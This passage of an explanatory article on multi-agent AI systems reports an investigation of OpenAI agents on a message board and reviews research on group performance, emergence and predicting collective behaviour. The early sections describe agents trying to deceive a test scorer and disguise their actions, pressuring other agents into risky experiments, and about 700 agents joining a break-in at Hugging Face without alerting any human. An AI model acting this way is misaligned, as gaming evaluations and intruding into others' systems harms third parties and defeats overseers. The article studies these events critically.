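| About 5 days | About 1,200 | Over 70,000, including files |

Part of the later growth came from new batches of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. Another channel had opened about five hours earlier than this one but attracted far fewer agents. The agent that wrote the first message did not know about that channel, and later took the replies as a sign that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

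About ten hours in, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder handed over its notes, and the newcomer became the main coordinator and a hub in the network, though nobody had given it that role. It sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on the first day to 5% by 11 July, as others coordinated more of the work. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on, and nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that could be traced back to it.

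The agents also developed rules for sharing work. An agent could declare itself the owner of a shared file, post HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, or post VETO to stop a plan. When one shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond, a teammate looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, received no veto and put a copy in place. The owner thanked the teammate after coming back.

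Other attempts went badly. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky step before going ahead. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD, and began to undo the changes. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing important messages with a digital key. Nineteen agents adopted this practice, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

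New habits did not always spread immediately. The first agent to create a personal mailbox never received a message in it. About five hours later, another agent set one up because the main list had become too long, apparently without knowing of the first attempt. This time other agents used mailboxes and copied the idea, and one later mailbox received 124 entries.

### Risks for the group and a shared mistake

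Some experiments could teach the other agents something but make the agent that ran them fail its own task. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressured them. One agent promised to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another insisted that it keep its word, arguing that the result could save hundreds of others. The first agent appears to have agreed, but the investigators could not confirm that it ran the experiment. Another volunteer's run ended just after its test, and the group warned everyone not to repeat the test.

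This was less generous than it sounds, because many of the volunteers assumed they had already failed. Agents with more to lose could be less willing. One agent had proposed a kind of experiment that would send back information after an agent finished its task. When its own turn came, it judged the risk too high for the likely benefit and removed what it had set up. Still, the investigators found many agents that helped others for nothing in return, and they did not notice any that used others' work without contributing.

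Much of the agents' effort rested on a mistaken belief about how they would be scored. They worked out the answers to the test within hours, but they had read a paper about it and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had got those answers. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Instead, hundreds of them spent days on ways to deceive the scorer. Some also experimented with disguising their actions, mainly for the same reason. Messages repeating the assumption made it look well established, although they added no evidence for it.

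### Joining the attack on Hugging Face

The search for information about the scorer led to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On the morning of 11 July, an agent found a way into part of its systems. The investigators followed 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. About 20% of them were already involved when word of the break-in spread, and the share soon rose to over 90%. In all, about 700 agents took part.

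It looks like one of Granovetter's crowds, in which each person who joins prompts the next. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was outside its task, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it." But the agents had also just received the same news about something they were all looking for, and they might have joined even if they had not known that others were doing so. The motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour fit this second explanation better:

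| Motive that appeared in an agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An AI model classified the agents' motives, and the investigators did not check its classifications closely. An agent could have several motives. If the classifications are roughly right, most agents joined the attack because it served an aim they already had, and relatively few joined because another agent had told them to.

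Very few agents declined to take part. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another wouldn't delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but otherwise carried on. When one agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of some data to request access, another vetoed this as manipulative, and the first agent complied. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

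Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven the investigators had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Something outside the agents' control probably ended their runs. Activity dropped sharply, but so many ordinary members had also stopped that the drop doesn't show whether the group could have carried on without its coordinators. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

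### Limits of the investigation

OpenAI chose the period that the investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They estimate that the transcripts cover slightly over 90% of the activity on the board.

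Nobody could read that much in six days, so AI agents did much of the analysis. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents under study. The investigators caught the model making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they warn that it may have made the group look better organised than it was. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the accounts of who persuaded whom.

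The transcripts also come from agents that used the board, and most of the tens of thousands in the test did not. So they show what agents did once they had joined a group, but not how likely an average agent would be to join one. OpenAI reported that agents had been using similar channels in training since May, so the behaviour began before July. The investigation did not cover how agents came to use those channels.

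### Why did the groups behave so differently?

The three populations differed in several ways at once:

| | Moltbook | Wiki | July message board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the agents | About 17,000 owners | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Task | Whatever the owner chose | Timed questions, with many agents on the same series | One test, with many agents stuck on impossible tasks |
| How long an agent was active | Days to months, waking every few hours | An hour or two | Up to several days |
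| What the agents built | Many posts, few exchanges | Shared answers, names and wording | Teams, coordinators and rules |

Shared aims probably explain most of the difference. On Moltbook, an agent gains almost nothing if another agent answers it. On the wiki, another agent's note could contain the next answer, and in July a way to bypass the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task. In both of these cases, agents with identical tasks sought each other out. The motives for joining the attack also fit this explanation, although a shared aim doesn't fully explain why an agent would give up its own chances to help others.

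Shared tools made the aims easier to act on. In July, an agent could post a working program, and another could run it within minutes and report the result. A Moltbook agent mostly writes text for others to read, and it may not wake even once in the three hours that the July board took to reach 1,188 messages. Running time also mattered, because an agent that runs for days can hand out work and wait for the results, which is hardly possible for one that disappears after an hour. The July coordinator took over partly because it had the larger budget.

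About 95% of the agents involved in July ran on a single internal research model, but it is harder to judge how much this mattered. The agents often understood terse, abbreviated messages that should have baffled a newcomer, and Wijk and colleagues suggest that identical or similar models working on similar tasks share a good deal of context without having to state it. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also joined in, so cooperation did not require every agent to run on the same model. One can't tell which model's agents were more inclined to join without knowing how many of each OpenAI had launched.

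Training may matter more than copying. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they treated requests from strangers as instructions. The models and settings behind Moltbook's agents are mostly unknown, so nobody can check whether those agents had similar training. A fairer comparison would put the same agents on the same message board, and vary whether they shared a task and whether they ran on one model or several. If agents with unrelated tasks still formed teams, their training would explain this better than their aims.

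## Can a group have abilities or aims that none of its members has?

The agents on the July message board divided up their work, and some wrote about themselves as a collective. A group like this can look like one large agent with its own skills and purposes. Researchers call this possibility emergent agency: goals or capabilities that appear only at the level of the group. The idea combines three claims, which need different evidence:

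- **Ability:** the group can do something that no member can do alone. To test this, one compares the group with a single agent that has the same resources.
- **Unity:** the group acts as one unit. Here the members' actions have to fit together in a way that studying each member separately would miss.
- **Aim:** the group pursues something that no member is pursuing. This takes group behaviour that the members' own goals don't explain.

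A group can have an ability that none of its members has without acting as a unit. For example, a crowd of strangers can guess a weight more accurately than any of them could alone. A group can also act as a unit without having an aim that its members lack, as a rowing crew does when every rower already wants to win.

### Why the budgets have to be equal

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* reports that a team of Claude agents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. But the team used 3.75 times as many tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Some of that gain could have come from the extra computation.

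Suppose one agent answers 70% of questions correctly. If five such agents answer independently and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote will be right 84% of the time. This improvement involves no interaction between the agents. To show that working together helps, a team must therefore do better than the majority vote, not just better than a single agent.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among five agents 74.7%. The vote counted the answers the debaters had given before they started talking, so the discussion took extra computation and made the result worse.

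Across the nine studies, a team beat a single answer in 123 comparisons that also reported a result for several independent answers. In 53 of these, the team did no better than the independent answers. Most of the team's wins over a single answer in those 53 cases were small enough to be due to chance. Six of the studies were sceptical audits, so these figures don't show how often teamwork fails in general.

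Discussion can hurt because agents also talk each other out of correct answers. Let *p* be the share of agents with the right answer, *u* the probability that a wrong agent switches to it during a round of discussion, and *v* the probability that a right agent abandons it. Then

new *p* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*u* − *pv*

and discussion lowers accuracy whenever *p* is above *u*/(*u* + *v*). If *u* is 20% and *v* is 10%, the limit is two-thirds. Agents that start at 50% rise to 55%, while agents that start at 80% fall to 76%. The formula ignores how many others hold each answer, which matters a great deal in practice. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment with a small Llama model, five debating agents ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

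In theory, too, a team whose members all start with the same information should have little advantage over a single agent. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, point out that an agent's messages derive from what it has read, so they can't contain more information about the answer than the original text did. A single agent that reads everything and uses it perfectly therefore can't do worse than a team working from messages. Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams the same token budget for reasoning about questions that require several linked facts. The single agent did about as well or better at every budget except the smallest, which left too little room for useful reasoning.

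Real models don't use everything they read, particularly when the text is long or cluttered, so a team of agents may be able to match a single agent. But the single agent may only need better instructions. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes developers who spent months building elaborate teams, then found that prompting one agent better worked equally well.

### Where teams gain and where they lose

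The broadest of these comparisons comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, who tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on tasks that require many steps and the use of tools. They compared a single agent with four kinds of small team. In one kind, the members worked separately and a program joined their results together. In the others, they worked under a coordinator, discussed the task among themselves, or did both. Average success rates were:

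| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | About 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | About 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | About 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

In financial analysis, one agent can read the news about a merger while another goes through company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. Crafting is harder to divide because it is a short sequence in which each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stones and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which everyone could already see, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

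Averaged over all tasks and kinds of team, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but results ranged from a gain of 81% to a loss of 70%. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total number of steps, but the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens. This makes the losses more convincing than the gains. The Minecraft teams did worse despite using more tokens, whereas extra computation may explain part of the improvement in financial analysis.

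Kim and colleagues also estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is only a rule of thumb. A single agent already succeeded at 63% of the office tasks, yet some teams did slightly better. The study's full statistical model also explains only 37% of the variation in results that weren't used to fit it.

The study's figures for error growth, 17.2-fold when agents work separately and 4.4-fold under a coordinator, estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong results. Single agents failed 53.4% of tasks on average and agents working separately failed 63.0%, a failure rate about 1.2 times as high. The program only joined the separate agents' results together, without a vote to filter out mistakes, so their poor performance is compatible with the good results of voting.

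Larger teams can find more simply by searching in more places. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview shared a forum while they looked for security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million. But the independent agents had to search the core of each project, and about half of the group's finds were elsewhere. In the core code, both methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The group did build its own tools and specialise. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the two methods complement each other.

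More agents also bring more overhead. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight members. Token use doesn't show which team size produced the best software.

A group can most clearly outperform its members when each of them knows something the others don't. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four agents shared favoured the wrong option, and the facts that showed which option was right were divided among them. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models chose correctly only 17–36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Most of these groups failed to combine the facts their members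 held.

### Information that only the group has

A group can succeed without acting as a unit. When Anthropic asked swarms of up to 80 agents to build a computer game, agents running older models often edited the same files and produced conflicting changes that nobody merged. Agents running some newer models avoided such conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Someone who counted only the merged changes could have mistaken agents working separately for a well-coordinated team.

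Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looks for coordination in the agents' behaviour itself, using the idea of information that several members hold jointly but none holds alone. Suppose Ann and Ben each toss a coin, each sees only their own, and the question is whether the coins match. If Ann sees heads, the chance of a match is still one half, because Ben's coin is equally likely to show heads or tails. Ben is in the same position, but together they can answer the question by combining their results.

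In general, the information that two sources give about something has four parts:

total = only in A + only in B + in both A and B + only in A and B together

For the matching coins, the first three parts are zero and the fourth, which Riedl calls synergy, is one bit, enough to answer one yes-or-no question. If Ann and Ben had looked at the same coin and the question was how it landed, the whole bit would be in the third part, which Riedl calls redundancy.

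In Riedl's experiment, ten GPT-4.1 agents each name a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know how many others there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose the target is 250 and everyone says 30, for a total of 300. If everyone then goes down by 10, the total is 200, and if everyone goes back up, it is 300 again. If only five agents go down, the total is 250 and the group succeeds. Agents that all react alike therefore keep missing the target, so they have to start acting differently from one another without communicating.

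Riedl measured how much information two agents' guesses in one round jointly gave about their guesses in the next. Short records can show joint information by chance, so he compared the real games with shuffled ones. One shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess. Another shifted each agent's guesses in time, which preserved each agent's own behaviour but stopped it lining up with the others'. Joint information above the shuffled level must come from how the agents' behaviour fits together.

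When the 600 games were pooled, it exceeded that level. But in a related test of whether the group's total predicts its next total better than the separate guesses do, only about 3.5% of games gave a significant result individually, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

The instructions changed the kind of coordination. One set of groups received only the rules. In a second set, each agent also had an invented personality, and in a third, the agents were also told to think about what the others might do. The guesses of three agents, taken together, helped to predict how far off the group would be next time only in the third set. These agents also settled into more distinct roles. But the guesses of three agents predicted the error no better than those of the best pair among them, so the groups showed no sign of a more complex three-way structure.

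Groups whose agents thought about each other did not succeed significantly more often than the other groups. Riedl found that synergy was associated with success only when redundancy was also high, meaning that the agents both complemented one another and moved in the same direction. He does not claim that ten agents are better at this task than one. Thinking about others can also backfire. Agents running Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before answering, sometimes got stuck deliberating endlessly about the group's feedback.

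*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers should apply tests of this kind before they call a team more than the sum of its parts. This would be better than inferring emergence from a high score, but the tests have limits. Riedl notes that synergy also occurs in very simple systems, so it is not a sign of thought or purpose. Traders in a market can also move together simply because they follow the same news. Shifting their trades in time would destroy that pattern just as it destroys real coordination, so a test of a market would first have to account for the news.

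### Does the group want anything?

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear in a network of agents, none of which has general ability by itself. One agent might search the web, another extract figures from documents and a third run calculations, while a coordinator sends each job to whichever agent does it best. Businesses would have a reason to build such networks because specialised agents would be cheap, and common standards for messages between agents would make the networks easier to build. General ability could then develop gradually, or arrive suddenly when somebody introduces a better coordinator.

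The comparisons with single agents don't rule this out, because the members of each group mostly had the same model and tools, whereas this proposal depends on members that differ. The scattered-facts experiment is a more relevant warning, since most groups failed to combine what their members knew. Single agents have also become much more capable since the paper appeared, so there are fewer tasks for which a network would be needed. Tomašev and colleagues suggest identifying such a network by checking whether groups of agents routinely solve tasks that no member can, across many fields. That would be good evidence that a group has abilities its members lack, but it wouldn't show whether the group has aims of its own.

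On aims, they suggest that a group could have "motivational states distinct from those of their constituents", as some philosophers believe companies do. A small example shows how a group can at least decide something that no member wants. Three agents have to decide on a purchase, which should go ahead only if the price is fair, the product works and the seller is honest:

| | Fair price? | Product works? | Honest seller? | Buy? |
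|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agent C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If they vote on each condition separately, the group buys, although every agent is against it.

On a more sceptical view, talk of a group's aims only summarises its members' incentives. The purchase follows entirely from three sets of opinions and a voting rule, and one odd decision is not a lasting aim. Tomašev and colleagues themselves describe another route to collective ability, in which agents respond to prices as traders do and need no common purpose. In a pricing game that Anthropic ran, sellers with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Each agent was trying to maximise its own profit, which is enough to explain the agreement without supposing that the group wanted high prices.

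The two views lead to different predictions about what happens when a group's members are replaced or given new instructions. If the group kept working towards the same end after such a change, even when this no longer served any of its members, it would be hard to describe its behaviour without saying it had an aim of its own. None of the experiments described here has shown this, so for now the sceptical view is the better starting point.

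### Testing the three claims on the July agents

The July message board offers good evidence that the group had at least one ability a lone agent lacked. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't watch how the answer is scored. Some agents left behind scripts that would alert the board when another program read the file containing the answer, and a few of these scripts did send alerts. A lone agent, however large its budget, would have learned nothing from the alerts because it would already have stopped running.

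Wijk and colleagues think that the group also reached other milestones that a single agent of similar capability could not have reached, even in a long run. But they could not determine how much coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer. A fair test would give the group's whole budget to one agent or to many isolated agents.

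The evidence that the group acted as a unit is mixed, since agents both built on and overwrote one another's work. Analysts could in principle adapt Riedl's method to the board's messages, but they would have to account for news that reached hundreds of agents at once, such as word of the break-in at Hugging Face.

The case for a separate group aim is the weakest of the three. The agents with impossible tasks all wanted to get past the scorer, which was also the group's aim. The scripts are harder to explain by individual aims, because the agents that left them behind gained nothing from them. One agent reasoned, in the investigators' paraphrase, that setting one up would be altruistic, but that makes helping others the agent's own aim. The agent that first suggested the scripts backed out when its own turn came, so the group's interests did not simply override those of its members. The large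 projects that Wijk and colleagues describe all served goals that individual agents had stated in their messages or reasoning.

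## Can the behaviour of a network be predicted in advance?

If agents react to only a few things, and researchers can measure those reactions, fairly simple mathematics can predict what a thousand agents will do together. Researchers can even calculate the point at which posts start reaching nearly everyone instead of dying out. Agents that remember, learn or differ from one another are much harder to predict. Close to a tipping point, a small measurement error can make a forecast badly wrong.

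### Predicting a cascade from one agent's answers

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) studied how political posts spread among agents running on Mistral 7B, a small open model. Each agent was instructed to act as a social media user who tries to maximise engagement. It saw a post such as "Migration must be limited", was told that *m* of the *k* accounts it followed supported the post, and answered yes or no to whether it would share the post. It had no memory of earlier decisions.

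The researchers first measured the response function *f*(*m*, *k*), the probability of a yes, by asking the model 200 times for each combination of *m* and *k*. They then ran cascades among 1,000 agents. A few randomly chosen agents shared the post at the start, and any other agent decided again each time another of its contacts shared it. The cascade ended when a round brought no new sharers.

An agent whose contacts share one after another gets several chances to join in. The probability that it has shared by the time *m* contacts have done so is

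*F*(*m*, *k*) = 1 − [1 − *f*(1, *k*)] × [1 − *f*(2, *k*)] × … × [1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)]

In an invented example, everyone has four contacts. An agent that hasn't yet shared decides again each time another contact does. It says yes with a probability of 5% after the first contact shares, 80% after the second, and 95% after the third or fourth. The probability that the agent has shared by the time two contacts have is therefore 1 − 0.95 × 0.20, or 81%. After three contacts, it is 99%.

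The next step is to work out how many contacts will share, which depends on the same process. Let *q* be the probability that a random link leads to an agent that ends up sharing, and *s* the share of agents that start. Then

*q* = *s* + (1 − *s*) *A*(*q*)

where *A*(*q*) is the probability that an agent shares in the end if each of its other *k* − 1 contacts does so with probability *q*. The unknown *q* is on both sides because each agent's decision depends on its contacts' decisions. To solve the equation, one puts *q* = 0 into the right-hand side, puts the result back in, and repeats this until the number stops changing. If agents have different numbers of contacts, *A* becomes an average in which an agent with *k* contacts counts *k* times, since *k* links lead to it. A last calculation of the same kind, now using all *k* contacts, turns *q* into the final share of agents. In the invented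 case it gives:

| Agents that share at the start | Agents that have shared at the end |
|---|---|
| 10% | 23% |
| 12% | 36% |
| 12.5% | Over 99% |

Given the measured responses, these equations closely predicted the real agents' cascades, including their tipping points, on two random networks and one with hubs. The main exception was a post about defunding the police, which spread slightly earlier than predicted.

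Much of this success follows from the experiment's design, as Baumann and Starnini acknowledge. The agents saw only the post and two numbers, and the researchers had already measured their response to exactly those inputs. The results when one of the numbers is left out are more informative.

### Why the number of contacts matters

An agent that sees 2 of its 10 contacts share a post has at most a 1% chance of sharing it too. For an agent that sees 20 of its 100 contacts share it, the chance is 20% to 94%, depending on the post. The proportion of contacts is the same in both cases, so these agents don't have a fixed threshold of the kind in Watts's cascade condition. Agents with many contacts share a post after a smaller proportion of them have shared it.

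Baumann and Starnini tested a forecast that ignored how many contacts each agent had. They averaged the measured responses over every number of contacts in a network, so that only the proportion mattered. In the network with hubs, most agents had three to five contacts. But the average weighted each number of contacts equally, so numbers of ten or more, which only 11% of agents had, made up 94% of the weight. The forecast therefore predicted that a tiny number of starters would set off the whole network. In the actual populations, it took between 6% and 15% of the agents, depending on the post.

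For a post supporting gun ownership, the averaged forecast could instead be too low. An agent with three contacts, one of whom had shared the post, shared it 82% of the time, compared with 45% under the averaged response. On a sparse network, where most agents have few contacts, the forecast therefore missed a cascade that spread from fewer than 2% of agents to about 73%. Because the direction of the error depends on the post, knowing the network alone is not enough to correct it.

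Some of the error comes from the crude average. A more sensible average weights each number of contacts by how many agents have it, but forecasts of final size using that average were still off by about three percentage points or more for every post and network.

The problem does not affect every task. In the naming game, an agent meets one partner at a time and never learns how many contacts it has, so Passaro and colleagues could reasonably reuse one table of responses on several networks. This reasoning does not apply to an agent that reads a whole feed before it decides.

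### A model borrowed from magnets

Measuring every possible situation takes a lot of work, so Zou's team instead recorded groups of agents in conversation and fitted a short formula to their behaviour. In each group, 32 agents with different personas or areas of expertise discussed a mathematics problem with two possible answers, or a political statement they could agree or disagree with. Each agent received a contact's messages under a heading that described the agent as tending to agree with the sender if their link was friendly, or to disagree if it was unfriendly. The agents answered again after each of eight rounds of messages.

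Like De Marzo's formula for majority-following, this one treats agents as if they were atoms in a magnet, but each agent now responds to its own contacts instead of the whole group. Opinions count as +1 or −1. The probability that an agent's next opinion is +1 is

*P* = 1 / [1 + exp(−*h*)], with *h* = *g* + *a* × (sum of friendly contacts' opinions) + *b* × (sum of unfriendly contacts' opinions)

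The model estimates *g*, the agent's own leaning on the question, from the persona and the question's wording. The weights *a* and *b* measure how strongly the two kinds of contact influence the agent. If *g* and *b* are zero and *a* is 1, an agent with three friendly contacts has a 95% probability of picking +1 when all three hold that opinion, and a 73% probability when two do.

The researchers fitted the formula on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, using networks it had not seen. Agents rarely changed their minds, so a rule that always predicts "no change" would look accurate. The team therefore gave equal weight to agents that changed and agents that didn't, and to the two opinions, so that copying the last opinion scores 50%. Across four small models and both kinds of question, the scores were:

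| Method | Next round | All eight rounds, from starting opinions only |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet model | 75–86% | 61–77% |
| Same, but with only the group's average opinion in place of contacts | 54–73% | 56–68% |
| No change | 50% | 53–65% |

The magnet model is clearly better at predicting the next round. For whole conversations, it beats the group average by up to 20 points, for GPT-4o-mini on political statements, but in three of the eight cases its advantage is at most one point. With GPT-4o-mini, it also worked on other kinds of network, including regular grids. In a newer test, 32 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 running DeepSeek V4 Flash shared one network. The magnet model again predicted the next round best, but for whole conversations about mathematics, the group average scored 71% and the magnet model 67%.

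The rightward drift in political discussions appeared with three of the four small models. The share of right-leaning groups rose from 75% to 96% for Gemma and from 30% to 37% for GPT-4o-mini, which leaned left throughout. Some drift was unrelated to the subject. On the mathematics questions, the share favouring one of the two answer labels fell from 39% to 16% for Llama, although each label was correct equally often. Someone who saw only the final answers could easily mistake such a preference for reasoning.

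### Better predictions of members, worse forecasts of the group

*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) tested whether a more accurate model of each agent gives a more accurate forecast of the group. The test covered 9,455 of the recorded conversations and used simpler formulas that left out the personas and the questions' wording.

Knowing the opinions of an agent's contacts improved predictions about that agent in all 16 combinations of model, question type and test. It usually improved forecasts of the group's average opinion too. Adding opinions from earlier rounds improved the individual predictions further but did not clearly improve the group forecasts. In one case, with Llama agents discussing political statements on unfamiliar networks, knowing the contacts' opinions improved the individual predictions but raised the error in the forecast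 group average from 0.42 to 0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1. A prediction model that ignored interaction was worst at predicting individuals but had a group error of only 0.17.

One model can predict individuals better than another and still predict the group worse. If half the people in a group each have a 90% chance of saying yes and the other half each have a 10% chance, half of the answers will be yes on average. A model that gives everybody 50% is poor at predicting individuals but exactly right about the group average. A model that gives the two halves 95% and 20% is much closer for each person, but both estimates are too high, so it predicts that 57.5% of answers will be yes. When a forecast runs for several rounds, such an error also feeds into the next round.

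Good enough individual predictions do guarantee a good group forecast, but the guarantee is weak. Let *D* be the total amount by which a model's predictions fall short of the best possible ones, using the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to what happens. Then

error in the group average ≤ 2 × √(*D*/2)

A conversation among 32 agents over eight rounds involves 256 decisions. If the model falls short by 0.01 on each, *D* is 2.56 and the limit is about 2.3, which rules out nothing because the scale is only two units wide. The only safe way to check a forecast of group behaviour is to compare it with how groups actually behave.

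### How a small error grows near a tipping point

If 12.5% of agents in the invented cascade share the post at the start, the forecast is that nearly everyone will share it. If the probability of sharing after two contacts were measured as 78% instead of 80%, the forecast would fall to 38%. An error of this size would be quite ordinary, because the typical sampling error of such a probability is about three percentage points with 200 queries.

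The error grows because each agent affects others. If one extra sharer leads on average to *r* more, and each of those to *r* more again, the total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

If each person who shares a post prompts an average of *r* others to share it, one extra sharer leads to an average total of 2 sharers, including the first, when *r* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. The tipping point is at *r* = 1, so forecasts are least reliable near it, where a small change in conditions matters most.

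### What would have to be measured

Baumann and Starnini made about two million queries for each post, using one model and one persona with no memory. The number of queries grows with the square of the largest number of contacts any agent has, because an agent with more contacts can see more different counts. Using ten personas and three models would require thirty times as many queries.

Memory makes prediction even harder, because forecasters need to know how an agent would respond to each history it might remember. In the naming game with two words and up to five remembered games, Flint and colleagues had to cover 1,365 histories. With ten words, each game has 100 possible results, and there are over ten billion histories. Forecasters would have to measure responses to a small share of these and guess the rest, and it isn't known whether language models respond regularly enough for that.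 Baumann and Starnini suggest adding one feature at a time, such as personas and then memory, until the forecast matches a full simulation. This would at least show which features matter for a particular kind of agent.

When no table is possible, one can still simulate the system in advance, as Bedau's definition of weak emergence implies. But a simulation with real language-model agents needs about as many model calls as the system itself, and it leaves out whatever its designers didn't think of. A simulation of the July message board might have shown that the agents would cooperate, but it is unlikely to have produced the same rules, coordinators and break-in on the same days.

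### When the members learn from each other

An agent that learns has a response function that keeps changing, partly because of what the others have learned. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, studied this with two simulated players, Alice and Bob, who repeatedly choose among 50 moves. Random numbers set what each pair of moves pays. Each player keeps a score *Q* for every move and updates it by

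new *Q* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q* + average payoff of that move against the opponent's current mix of moves

Moves with higher scores become more likely. The number *α* is the rate of forgetting, so a small *α* means a long memory.

The players often never settled, even though nothing in this rule is random. If one player's gain was roughly the other's loss and memories were short, they usually arrived at a fixed mix of moves. If the payoffs were unrelated and memories were long, their choices went round in cycles or became chaotic. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until they dominate. If an error doubles at every step, an error of one part in a million grows as large as the whole system in 20 steps, and measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only ten steps. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) extends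 the model and finds that such complex behaviour becomes "ubiquitous" when there are many players. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds that chaos is possible even with two players and two moves each.

These results suggest that networks of learning agents could behave chaotically, but they don't show how common this would be. The random games lack the structure of real ones, and real players may not learn by this rule. Galla and Farmer report that settings estimated from experiments with people lie near or inside the chaotic range, though most of those experiments used games with few moves. The Q-learning sellers in Calvano's market also learned from each other, but they settled on steady prices. Most agents in the experiments on language models could learn only from a short record of recent events, so agents that keep notes for months would be a better test.

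Some things are predictable even in the chaotic range. Galla and Farmer could tell roughly from the payoffs and the players' memory whether play would settle. Chaotic play typically had long quiet periods broken by bursts of large changes.

### How much is luck?

Salganik's parallel music markets showed that the same songs can have different fates. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, asked how much of such success anyone could predict. They divide it into skill, which covers every stable quality of a person or product, and luck, which covers the rest. The best possible forecast knows the skill exactly. Its score is

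*R*² = 1 − (variation that remains when skill is known) / (total variation)

It is 1 if skill decides everything and 0 if luck does.

They then tried to predict how often people would retweet each of 852 million tweets containing links, all posted in February 2015, using only what was known before each tweet was posted. Information about the content helped very little, giving a score well below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave nearly 0.2. Adding how often people had retweeted that user before raised the score to 0.42, or 0.48 for tweets with complete data. Further information hardly helped. With a score of 0.48, the typical error is still 72% as large as the error from predicting the average for every tweet.

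This is the score of the best model that Martin and colleagues found, and a better one may exist. But they had far more data than forecasters usually do, and one simple fact about the user predicted almost as well as all the data combined, which suggests that much of the unexplained variation is luck. Their simulations of a similar network support this. Scores could be higher with perfect knowledge, but they fell substantially with slight uncertainty about a product's quality.

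AI agents make prediction somewhat easier, because researchers can measure how they respond to a post before anyone publishes it. But their replies are still partly random. Zou's team ran each group four times with the same personas, question and network, and the runs often ended differently.

### Warning signs before a tipping point

Instead of predicting a tipping point from the members' behaviour, one could watch the whole system for signs that it is getting close. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed such early-warning signals, the best known of which is slowing recovery. Suppose a system returns to normal after each small disturbance, and a fraction *r* of the deviation is left after each step. As the system approaches a tipping point, *r* approaches 1:

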